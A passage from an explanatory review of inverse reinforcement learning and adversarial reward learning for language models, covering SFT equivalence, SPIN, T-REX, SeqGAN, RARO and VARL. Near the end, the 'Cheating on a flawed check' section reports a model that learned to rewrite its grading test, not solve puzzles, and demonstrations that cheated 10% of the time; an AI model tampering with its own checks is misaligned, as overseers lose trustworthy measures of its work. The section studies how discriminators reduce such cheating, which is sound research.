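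The sign of the reward can also matter. When every step earns its own reward, −log(1 − D) encourages a policy to prolong the episode because it is always positive, and log D encourages it to end early because it is always negative. Damani and colleagues wanted a positive reward for another reason. They multiply the discriminator's score by the result of an automatic check, so an incorrect answer earns zero. The log-odds can be negative, so using them as the score would give a correct answer that looked unlike the expert's less reward than an incorrect one.

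### Instability and its remedies

Adversarial training is unstable because the policy and the discriminator each change while the other is learning from them. In the three-answer example, suppose each round trains the policy to its optimum with no penalty. Starting from the reference policy's discriminator, the policy soon gives only the third answer. After refitting, the discriminator assigns that answer D = 0.33 and the other two D = 1, since now only the expert gives them. The policy then switches to one of those two, the discriminator lowers that answer's score, and the cycle continues without converging. Small policy updates prevent this, so guided cost learning and GAIL both limit how far the policy can move in each round.

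The opposite problem occurs when the discriminator learns much faster than the policy. A large network can memorise the demonstrations and reject all other outputs with near certainty, even good ones. By comparison, the best possible discriminator in the three-answer example is right only 70% of the time against the reference policy, and 50% of the time once the policy matches the expert. Damani and colleagues update their discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest answers falls below 80%. They also train it alone for the first 20 steps, so that the policy doesn't begin by learning from random scores. Ho and Ermon instead suggested training the policy first, by cloning the expert.

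A discriminator can also forget how to detect a mistake once the policy stops making it, because the discriminator is no longer trained on examples of it. The mistake may then return. Damani and colleagues therefore draw half of the policy's answers in each discriminator batch from recent output and half at random from all its output since training began.

However, old answers make the reward less accurate. Suppose the policy already matches the expert, but half of the discriminator's negative examples still come from the reference policy. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives log-odds of −0.69, 0 and 0.51. All three should be zero, but instead they push the policy past the expert towards the third answer. The error shrinks as newer answers fill the store.

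All of this increases the compute needed for training, because a second model has to learn alongside the policy and the policy has to keep generating new answers for it. Damani and colleagues say their measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

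## What a learned reward adds to imitation

Adversarial IRL needs a second model and new answers generated throughout training, while SFT needs only the demonstrations. A short proof suggests that these additions may not improve the result, because under certain premises, inferring a reward from demonstrations and then training on it produces exactly the same model as SFT.

### When IRL reduces to SFT

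Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) both treat IRL for text as a likelihood problem. They look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demos}}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here π_r is the best policy for the reward r under the KL penalty. Every policy π is the best one for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Searching through all rewards is therefore the same as searching through all policies, and the problem becomes

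$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demos}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is SFT, and β and the reference policy no longer appear. In the three-answer example, SFT on the expert's answers converges to the expert's probabilities, the same ones IRL reaches through a learned reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this equivalence for step-by-step decisions and calls rewards of the form β log π myopic. Under such a reward, every state has a value of zero. An action's value is therefore just its immediate reward, so reinforcement learning gains nothing by planning ahead.

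The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues write the gradient of the likelihood as a difference between two averages, one over the expert's answers and one over the model's own:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)\big]$$

The second average, which they believe helps the model separate good answers from bad ones by contrast, is always zero, because a model's probabilities add up to 1 and can't all rise together. Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and one parameter sets the balance. Raising that parameter increases log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and decreases log π(B) at a rate of 0.8. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, these rates average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Swamy,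 Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the second average is a policy gradient in which every answer earns the same reward. A policy gradient, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) presents beside the SFT gradient, multiplies each answer's term by its reward, so the model's own answers can change the model on average only if their rewards differ.

The equivalence depends on three premises:

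- Any function can serve as the reward, or at least the available rewards match the available policies one to one. A bounded score or a penalty on large rewards breaks this premise.
- Training finds the exact optimum. Language-model training doesn't, and Li and colleagues prove only that their algorithms approach a point where the gradient is zero.
- Both methods use the same data. Rankings, automatic checks and additional prompts all break this premise.

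When one of these fails, IRL and SFT can produce different models, but the failure alone doesn't make IRL's model the better one.

### Restricting the reward

Li and colleagues give a small example in which the first premise fails. A prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, IRL does best by giving the third answer a reward of R and the others 0. When R = β, the resulting probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. When R = 3β, the third answer's probability is 0.91. The policy therefore keeps some of the pretrained model's knowledge. This benefit comes from limiting which policies are allowed, since SFT would give the same result if it searched only the policies that these rewards can produce.

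Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a softer restriction in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted *inverse soft Q-learning*, a method that skips the separate reward network and trains a policy π together with a value function v. These two imply a reward for each token, by the formula that Cao and colleagues used to study ambiguity. For an expert who adds token a to text s and so produces text s′, the loss is

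$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2$$

The first term is the SFT loss. The bracketed expression is the implied reward divided by λ, so the second term penalises large rewards on demonstrated tokens. Setting λ to zero reduces the objective to SFT.

The values come from the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the SFT loss doesn't change. The shift does affect the penalty, which pulls the logit of each demonstrated token towards the value of the text that the token leads to. Later parts of an answer therefore affect how the model learns the earlier ones. The method can train on the demonstrations alone, without samples from the model.

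Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with SFT on summarisation, school mathematics and translation tasks, using T5 and PaLM 2 models. The T5 models, which had 250 million to 3 billion parameters, improved a little in task performance and more in the diversity of their answers. When the researchers trained on small subsets of a summarisation dataset, SFT's performance fell over time because of overfitting, but the penalised version's did not. Adding a plain entropy bonus to SFT did not give it the same protection.

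Some translation runs mixed the model's own outputs into the training data, so the effect of the penalty can also be separated from the effect of those outputs. The table gives test-set BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. The penalised column uses the λ that scored best on separate development data.

| Share of the model's own outputs | No penalty (λ = 0) | With the penalty |
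|---|---|---|
| None | 32.34 | 34.63 |
| 10% | 32.77 | 34.50 |
| 20% | 32.31 | 34.54 |

The penalty added about two points in every row, and the model's own outputs added almost nothing.

### Training on the model's own outputs

A robot that learns from its own actions during training can learn to recover from its mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a toy problem to test whether this also applies to text. An agent had to move along a row of cells, but 10% of its moves took it off the row by mistake. When it could return, training the agent on its own attempts raised its success rate by more than 11% compared with training on demonstrations alone. When it couldn't return, the difference was within the margin of error. Text resembles the second case because a model can't delete a token it has written. It can add a correction, but the mistake stays in the text, and polished demonstrations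 seldom show how to continue from there.

On school mathematics problems, adding the model's own outputs improved accuracy only slightly but made the answers considerably more diverse. It also made training much slower. For the smallest T5 model, an update took 189 milliseconds with SFT and 196 with the penalised loss, but generating a batch of answers took another 443.

A more influential claim for a model's own outputs came from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, starts with an SFT model and repeats two steps. The current model p_t answers the prompts in the SFT dataset, and training then produces a new model p that separates the demonstrations y from those answers y′. The loss is

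$$\log\big(1+e^{-u}\big), \qquad u = \lambda\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}$$

SPIN uses the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The log ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's serves as the discriminator's score, so SPIN needs no separate discriminator.

Swamy and colleagues later proved that if −u replaces the logistic function as the loss, and the model draws new answers at every update, SPIN's average update is the same as SFT's. The actual method also starts each round in the direction of SFT, because the current and old models are then identical, u is zero for every pair, and the average gradient is λ/2 times the SFT gradient. Any advantage over SFT must come from later in the round, when the methods diverge because the logistic function gives less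 weight to pairs that the model already separates and the rejected answers still come from the old model.

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN can settle only where the model matches the demonstrations, but this doesn't guarantee that it gets there. By their formula, a round of exact training gives

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}}{p_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a single round would reach the demonstrators' distribution. With λ = 2, each round would halve the remaining error in the log-probabilities. With λ = 0.5, the policy in the three-answer example would alternate between the reference policy and probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.87. In practice, each round stops well before the exact optimum, so the result depends on the amount of training per round as well as on λ.

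Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT, and used 50,000 prompts from the same SFT dataset. Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 and 1.32 points in the first two rounds. Further epochs of SFT added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also scored higher than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

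When Li and colleagues ran SPIN on the same model and benchmarks, the average score rose from 59.48 to 61.02 after two rounds, a gain of 1.54 points compared with the 3.98 that Chen and colleagues found. The two groups' starting scores also differ by more than a point, so their evaluations can't have been identical. Li and colleagues' own version, which regenerates the model's answers more often, reached 61.03. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the averages were 37.27 for SFT, 37.35 for one round of SPIN and 37.69 for the best of their own settings. These results support the view that training on the model's own outputs has a modest benefit over more SFT, though its size is uncertain. They provide little evidence about which way of using those outputs is best.

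### A reward simpler than the policy

Ng and Russell originally argued for IRL on the grounds that a reward may describe a task more concisely than a policy does. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A learner needs only a few comparisons to learn that good paths reach the goal without crossing walls, but to learn the policy directly, it must see which way to go from every cell. If this also holds for text, a learner could fit the reward accurately with fewer examples than the policy would require, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy.

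A policy can be much harder to learn than its corresponding reward, even though the equivalence proof shows that every reward corresponds to a policy. Converting a policy into a reward takes only a logarithm, but converting a reward into a policy requires accounting for the answers each token could lead to. For example, the probability of an answer's first token depends on the rewards of all the answers that begin with it.

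Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on preference data rather than demonstrations. They trained Pythia models to summarise online posts, using the same human comparisons in two ways. In offline DPO, they trained the policy directly on the comparisons. In online DPO, they first fitted a reward model to the comparisons, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and trained it on the ones that scored highest and lowest. Both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same optimiser and settings, and the reward model was the same network with one extra layer. The online version had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of data.

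They then tested whether online training leads because the reward is simpler than the policy. If so, the lead should disappear when the policy is as simple as the reward, or the reward as complicated as the policy. For two-word summaries, which take almost no planning, online training gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written reference summary, which a reward model could calculate only by memorising the references. In a separate test, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

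This evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, but other explanations could also account for it. Two-word summaries leave less room for one answer to be better than another, and a reward model that can't predict the overlap score would be of little use for any kind of training. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives.

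The result does not apply directly to IRL, because IRL has no annotators' comparisons to learn from. The difference between demonstrations and a model's outputs may also be simple, but it could be in formatting rather than quality.

### Choosing among candidates

A reward model can improve answers without further training of the generator. In *best-of-N* sampling, the generator writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The system can also score answers by the log ratio of an SFT model's probability to the reference policy's, so a separate reward model helps only if it ranks answers better than this ratio does.

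Swamy and colleagues compared three rewards on a summarisation task: an ordinary reward model, the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, and DPO's reward, which subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities from that sum. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices best and DPO's reward worst, and best-of-N results followed the same order as N increased. However, all three had learned from comparisons.

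Li and colleagues compared SFT with two IRL methods using demonstrations alone. They took a dataset of paired answers, discarded the rejected ones and trained on the rest. On test pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, while both IRL methods ranked the pair correctly on average.

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how well the rewards implied by their models agreed with standard quality scores. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The IRL models' own outputs made up 10% of their training mixture, which the researchers found important for consistent correlations.

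| Task | Quality score | IRL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

SFT is a weak baseline here, because the implied reward depends on the overall level of the logits, which SFT leaves arbitrary. The correlations also pool answers to all the validation prompts, so some of the agreement may come from differences between prompts, which don't help a system choose between two answers to the same prompt. The correlation is weak for mathematics, where choosing the right candidate would be most valuable.

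More generally, *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that when implied rewards are learned from a fixed dataset, the learner can evaluate them only at points in the demonstrations, and only approximately. With text, the next state is always known, so a program can calculate the implied reward of any answer. But that reward may be inaccurate if training included no answers like the one being scored.

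### Prompts without demonstrations

SFT needs an answer for every prompt, but a reward model can score whatever the policy writes for a prompt without one. A team with a thousand demonstrations and a million unanswered prompts could therefore in principle train on all of them. This relies on the reward's features meaning the same thing for the new prompts as for the demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues tried this by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, for which they had no human comparisons, and labelling the policy's summaries with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training set but barely improved the win rate. The added prompts came from the same summarisation task, and the original prompts may already have covered most of what the policy could learn from the reward model. The test does not show whether unanswered prompts help when demonstrations cover only part of a task.

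### Going beyond the demonstrator

A method that aims to match the demonstrations is aiming for the demonstrators' level of performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on SPIN. They describe their data as human-annotated, but the dialogues came from an OpenAI model, so the ceiling in their experiments was that model's performance.

A learner can still outdo a demonstrator whose mistakes are random. If the third answer in the running example is the correct one, the overshooting that a weak KL penalty allows improves on the expert. SFT offers a similar gain without a reward through low-temperature sampling, which favours the tokens to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Neither approach helps when the demonstrator's most common answer is wrong.

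To correct consistent mistakes, a learner needs information that the demonstrations don't contain. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each state a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For a worse trajectory τᵢ and a better one τⱼ, the loss is

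$$-\log \frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j} r(s)}}$$

A reward can be learned from ranked demonstrations by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to whole demonstrations. The ranking rules out the all-zero reward, which would score every demonstration the same. Suppose a robot makes three runs at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the faster runs are ranked higher. Ordinary feature matching would reproduce the average speed of 2. A reward that increases with speed fits the ranking and would also score a run at 6 metres per second above all three demonstrations.

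For their simulated running tasks, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent at successive stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They kept only the worst ones, as few as nine for some tests. To get enough training data, they drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step fragments and labelled each pair by which full run ranked higher. Some labels were wrong, since a poor run can contain a good stretch. They then trained a new policy on the average reward predicted by five networks trained on these labels, plus a standard penalty for effort. They report that their method, T-REX, often achieved more than twice the score of the best demonstration across these tasks and a set of Atari games.

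The ranking doesn't determine how far a trend continues. A reward that peaks at 3.5 metres per second fits the three runs just as well as one that keeps rising with speed, and which one is learned depends on how the network extrapolates. For text, someone would also have to provide the ranking, and if the better answers happened to be longer, a reward for length would fit it too. Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told which features are good and which are bad. Like a ranking, that information has to come from outside the demonstrations.

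## Training language models with rewards from demonstrations

Researchers began training text generators against discriminators in the mid-2010s, using small networks that learned to write from scratch. Newer methods start from a capable language model. Some have the discriminator reason before it decides, and others combine its score with an automatic check.

### Early adversarial text generators

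In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would make the picture more convincing. A word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can, so *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats the generator as a policy and trains it by policy gradient, with the discriminator's probability D as the reward.

Their discriminator judges only finished texts. To estimate the value of choosing word a after the text s, the generator completes the text N times, and SeqGAN averages the scores of the completed versions:

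$$Q(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(y^{n})$$

If four completions of a caption that begins "A dog" score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, then the estimated value of "dog" is their average, 0.5. The generator starts with likelihood training, the same procedure as SFT, and then training alternates between the generator and the discriminator. Yu and colleagues reported significant improvements over likelihood training on synthetic sequences, poems, speeches and music.

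Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix two weaknesses of this approach. A discriminator that confidently rejects every generated text gives the generator little to learn from, and the generator tends to repeat a few safe patterns (*mode collapse*). They instead used maximum-entropy IRL, with a reward network that scores every word and an entropy bonus for the generator. As in guided cost learning, they estimated the normalising sum from the generator's samples. Demonstrations don't determine how to divide a text's reward among its words, so word-level scores may speed up training but add no information about what the writers valued.

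Shi and colleagues trained each method on 80,000 image captions and compared its output with 5,000 test captions, measuring quality and variety separately. The quality score (BLEU) measures how much the generated captions overlap with the test captions. The coverage score swaps the two sets to measure how much of the test set the generated captions cover. The table gives the scores for sequences of up to four words. LeakGAN is another adversarial method from the same period.

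| Method | Quality | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.523 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 0.615 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.622 |

SeqGAN gained a little quality over likelihood training but lost more coverage, so its combined score was lower. LeakGAN scored higher on quality than real captions did, which a generator can achieve by repeating the most common phrases. The IRL method came close to real captions on both measures. However, the comparison gives only one pair of scores per method, and a model trained by likelihood can also trade variety for quality when sampled at a lower temperature. In 2020, Caccia and colleagues concluded that early language GANs did worse than likelihood training.

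These methods were also sensitive to the training schedule. Shi and colleagues found that the best number of rounds of likelihood training beforehand was 50 for sequences of 20 tokens but only 10 for sequences of 40. They trained the reward network for ten rounds for each round of generator training.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

A pretrained language model can already write grammatically, so it doesn't need a discriminator to teach it that. The case for adversarial training is stronger when the demonstrations leave out part of what the model has to produce. For example, reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, but most expert answers don't show the expert's working.

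For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over all the reasoning z that could precede it:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

Suppose a model writes one of two lines of reasoning equally often, then gives the expert's answer 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. The answer's total probability is the sum over both lines, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. When reasoning can run to 2,000 tokens, there are too many possible lines to list, so a trainer can't compute the sum or its gradient exactly. A trainer can apply SFT to the answers alone, but this teaches the model to answer without reasoning.

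Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL to pursue the same likelihood indirectly. Because IRL and SFT are equivalent, SFT is usually the better choice, as it takes less compute. But here the trainer can't compute the likelihood that SFT needs. The trainer can still pursue the equivalent IRL objective by sampling answers from the model and comparing them with the expert's. The reward depends only on the question and the answer, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to a good answer.

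Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses a language model as the discriminator, or *critic*, which reasons in writing before giving a verdict. In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy", and the reward r is the probability of the label "expert". The maximum-entropy gradient raises r for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's. Lowering r raises the probability of "policy", so both changes make the correct label more likely. The trainer can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning for the critic too, with a reward of 1 for each correct label.

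A discriminator trained with the usual loss estimates how much more likely an answer is to come from the expert than from the policy, but a critic that gets a reward of 1 for each correct label does best by always choosing the more likely label, however small the difference. In the three-answer example, a perfect critic would give the third answer a reward of 1, the first a reward of 0, and no answer a reward in between.

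The simple version also becomes unstable as the policy improves. Once the policy's answers resemble the expert's, the critic can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes random. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic both answers to the same question and allow three verdicts: the first answer, the second, or a tie. The rewards are

| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
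| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The values for a tie are those used for mathematics. They make it best for the critic to call a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident which answer is the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, the policy then earns a steady 0.6 instead of a reward that depends on a random guess. If the critic never calls a tie, a policy answer that differs from the expert's earns more than 0.6 on average only if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time. For poetry, a tie earns the critic 0.5, the same as a random guess earns on average.

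Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each question, with reasoning.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, without the policy's reasoning, and its verdict sets the policy's reward.
3. The critic also judges a separate batch of pairs to earn its own reward. Half of the pairs come from the newest answers and half from a store of all earlier ones.
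4. GRPO updates the model on both tasks at once, because the same network serves as policy and critic.

The critic starts out judging quality because its prompt instructs it to decide which answer is correct in mathematics, or to compare two poems as a literary critic. But its training reward depends only on picking the expert's answer, so training would equally favour any other cue that identified the expert.

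### Puzzles, mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models, which had not been trained to reason at length. In the first task, Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers dropped the puzzles it couldn't solve. The second task uses DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, from which they used only the final answers.

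The table compares RARO with several other ways of using the same demonstrations, giving the percentage of test problems solved with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. For "explained answers", the starting model wrote reasoning to justify each expert answer, and SFT then used the reasoning and answer together. DPO trained the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own. "Answer likelihood" used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. The method in the last row used an automatic check of the answer.

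| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Explained answers | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Answer likelihood | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Automatic check | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

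In every column, RARO came first among the methods that train without a check. On Countdown, it nearly matched training with the check. On DeepMath with the largest model, it achieved 60% of the improvement over the starting model that training with the check did. Each DeepMath figure has a sampling error of about two points, so RARO's lead of 3.6 points with the smallest model is weak evidence, and its lead of 8.2 points with the largest is much stronger. The sampling error reflects the choice of test problems and does not include variation between training runs.

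The difference between the tasks probably reflects how easily the critic can check an answer. On Countdown, it only has to do the arithmetic. In one example, it calculates that (45 − 23) + (20/10) is 24 and the other expression is 87, and picks the first. On DeepMath, it often has to solve the problem itself. It does have one advantage over a judge that sees a single answer. One of the two answers it sees is always the expert's, so if they agree, it can call a tie without solving the problem.

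The Countdown results also suggest that the policy learned to use its reasoning. SFT solved 40.7% of the puzzles regardless of the token limit. RARO solved 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 54.4% with 2,048. The model trained with 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% with 4,096 at test time. In its written reasoning, the model tries combinations one after another, notes whether each is too high or too low, and stops when one works.

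For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each one. GPT-5 also judged the results by comparing the model's poem with the original on 256 test prompts. The 7-billion-parameter RARO model won 25.0% of these comparisons, while the best alternative won 5.9%. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5 chose the model's poems as often as the originals. No human readers judged the poems, so the result shows an improvement only by GPT-5's judgement, which may not match a poet's.

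After training, the critic can help choose among several answers. Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament in which the critic judged each pair four times and the majority decided. With 16 candidates per problem, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. In poetry, the same procedure left its win rate at 25.0% but raised the 3-billion-parameter model's from 17.2% to 21.9%. Every pair the critic saw in training had included an expert's answer. Its skill carried over to pairs of the model's own answers in mathematics, but less reliably in poetry.

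### Removing parts of RARO

Cai and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4 | – |
| No ties | 38.6 | – |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 | The policy's reward varied widely |
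| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9 | The critic always called a tie |
| No store of old answers | 35.4 | The critic's reward swung up and down, then the critic called only ties |

Each of the last three changes removed roughly 40% to 50% of the improvement over the starting model's accuracy of 29.6%, leaving it close to that of SFT (35.7%). The differences for ties and for the shared network are close to the sampling error. Without the store, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic kept forgetting.

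In the full method, the critic labeled about 70% of cases as ties after roughly 150 steps. If this figure comes from the same DeepMath runs, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers, since the trained model solved only 41% of the test problems. The reward was useful on average but unreliable for individual answers.

A RARO training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than a step that used an automatic check. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic's judgments aren't useful until it has had some training. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated throughout training. Cai and colleagues report that the critic can prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a compact set of criteria from its explanations. RARO therefore produces a better policy and a usable judge, but it does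 not produce a stable, readable description of what the experts valued.

### Combining a discriminator with an automatic check

Even where an automatic check exists, it usually covers only part of what people want. A program can pass its tests and still be hard to read. Damani and colleagues call their method for such tasks VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Its reward for an answer y is

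$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\; D(\phi(y), x)$$

where c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, D is the discriminator's output, and the feature map φ selects what the discriminator judges. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, since its score makes no difference to the others. It can then learn how correct answers differ from the demonstrations instead of learning to spot obvious failures.

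A policy's average reward is its pass rate times the average score of its passing answers. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.4 earns 0.24, while one that passes 80% of the time with an average score of 0.1 earns 0.08. A correct answer that the discriminator confidently rejects earns hardly more than a wrong one, although Damani and colleagues say this arrangement puts correctness first.

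The researchers first tested VARL on bug fixing, using 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with tests and a person's corrected version. People usually change only a few tokens to fix a bug, so they measured how much of the program each model changed as well as how often the result passed the tests. VARL raised the pass rate from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone achieved about the same pass rate but produced much larger changes, often complete rewrites, even though the prompt asked the model not to rewrite everything.

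One faulty program in the paper sorts a list but stores the output of Python's sort command, which is empty, instead of the sorted list. The SFT model corrected a different mistake but not this one. The model trained only on tests replaced the program with a new function that used a different, incorrect calculation. VARL's model moved the sort to its own line, corrected the other mistake and kept the rest of the program.

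When Damani and colleagues used the discriminator's score without the tests, the edits stayed small but the pass rate didn't improve. The discriminator had learned what human fixes look like but not whether they work. RARO's critic did teach correctness, perhaps because it reasons and compares two answers, while VARL's discriminator is a classifier that gives a probability for a single answer. RARO's results support this explanation, since accuracy fell when either the reasoning or the comparison was removed.

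The second task was writing stories for prompts from Reddit. The "check" was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which judged whether the generated story was better than a person's. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results with a different prompt, to make it harder for the policy to succeed by exploiting how one model scores stories. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on Gemini's verdict alone did.

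However, training on the verdict alone made the stories more alike. GPT-5.5 labelled the stories on 15 properties, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the stories from verdict-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, while stories from the other methods almost never were. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones. This was partly expected, because VARL's discriminator read summaries covering tone, structure and descriptive detail, which overlap with the 15 properties.

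### Cheating on a flawed check

The third task, Countdown-Code, examines what happens when a model can tamper with the test used to grade it. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a test program in another, and must return both, with the puzzle solved and the test unchanged. The training reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, so a model can also earn it by changing the test to accept anything. To measure cheating, the researchers also ran each solution against the original test.

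OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning. When they used the flawed check alone, the model soon stopped attempting the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the original test achieved.

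A KL penalty did not prevent the cheating. The researchers tried coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time in every case, compared with 1% for VARL. They explain that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so switching to it adds little to the penalty. The penalty is also small compared with the reward. If the reference policy cheats 10% of the time, like the demonstrations, a policy that gives only those cheating answers, in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 from the reference. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, while passing the test earns 1. If the reference cheated only once in a thousand answers, the penalty would still be just 0.07.

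The discriminator's score for cheating answers, by contrast, falls as cheating spreads. Suppose it can detect only whether an answer cheats, and that half of the policy's passing answers do. The best discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, so honest answers score nearly four times as high. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero, which fits this account.

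But matching the demonstrations doesn't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. At that level, the policy cheats less often than the demonstrations do, so a perfect discriminator would give a cheating answer about 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, which would push the policy back towards 10%. The store of earlier answers may have kept the scores of cheating answers down, because it still contained some from the brief rise. Another possible explanation is that a policy that hardly ever cheats produces few cheating answers for training to reinforce. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or vary the share of demonstrations that cheat. Damani and colleagues say only that the discriminator can push against cheating when the demonstrations contain good behaviour, but won't always succeed.

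### Adding or multiplying, and what the discriminator reads

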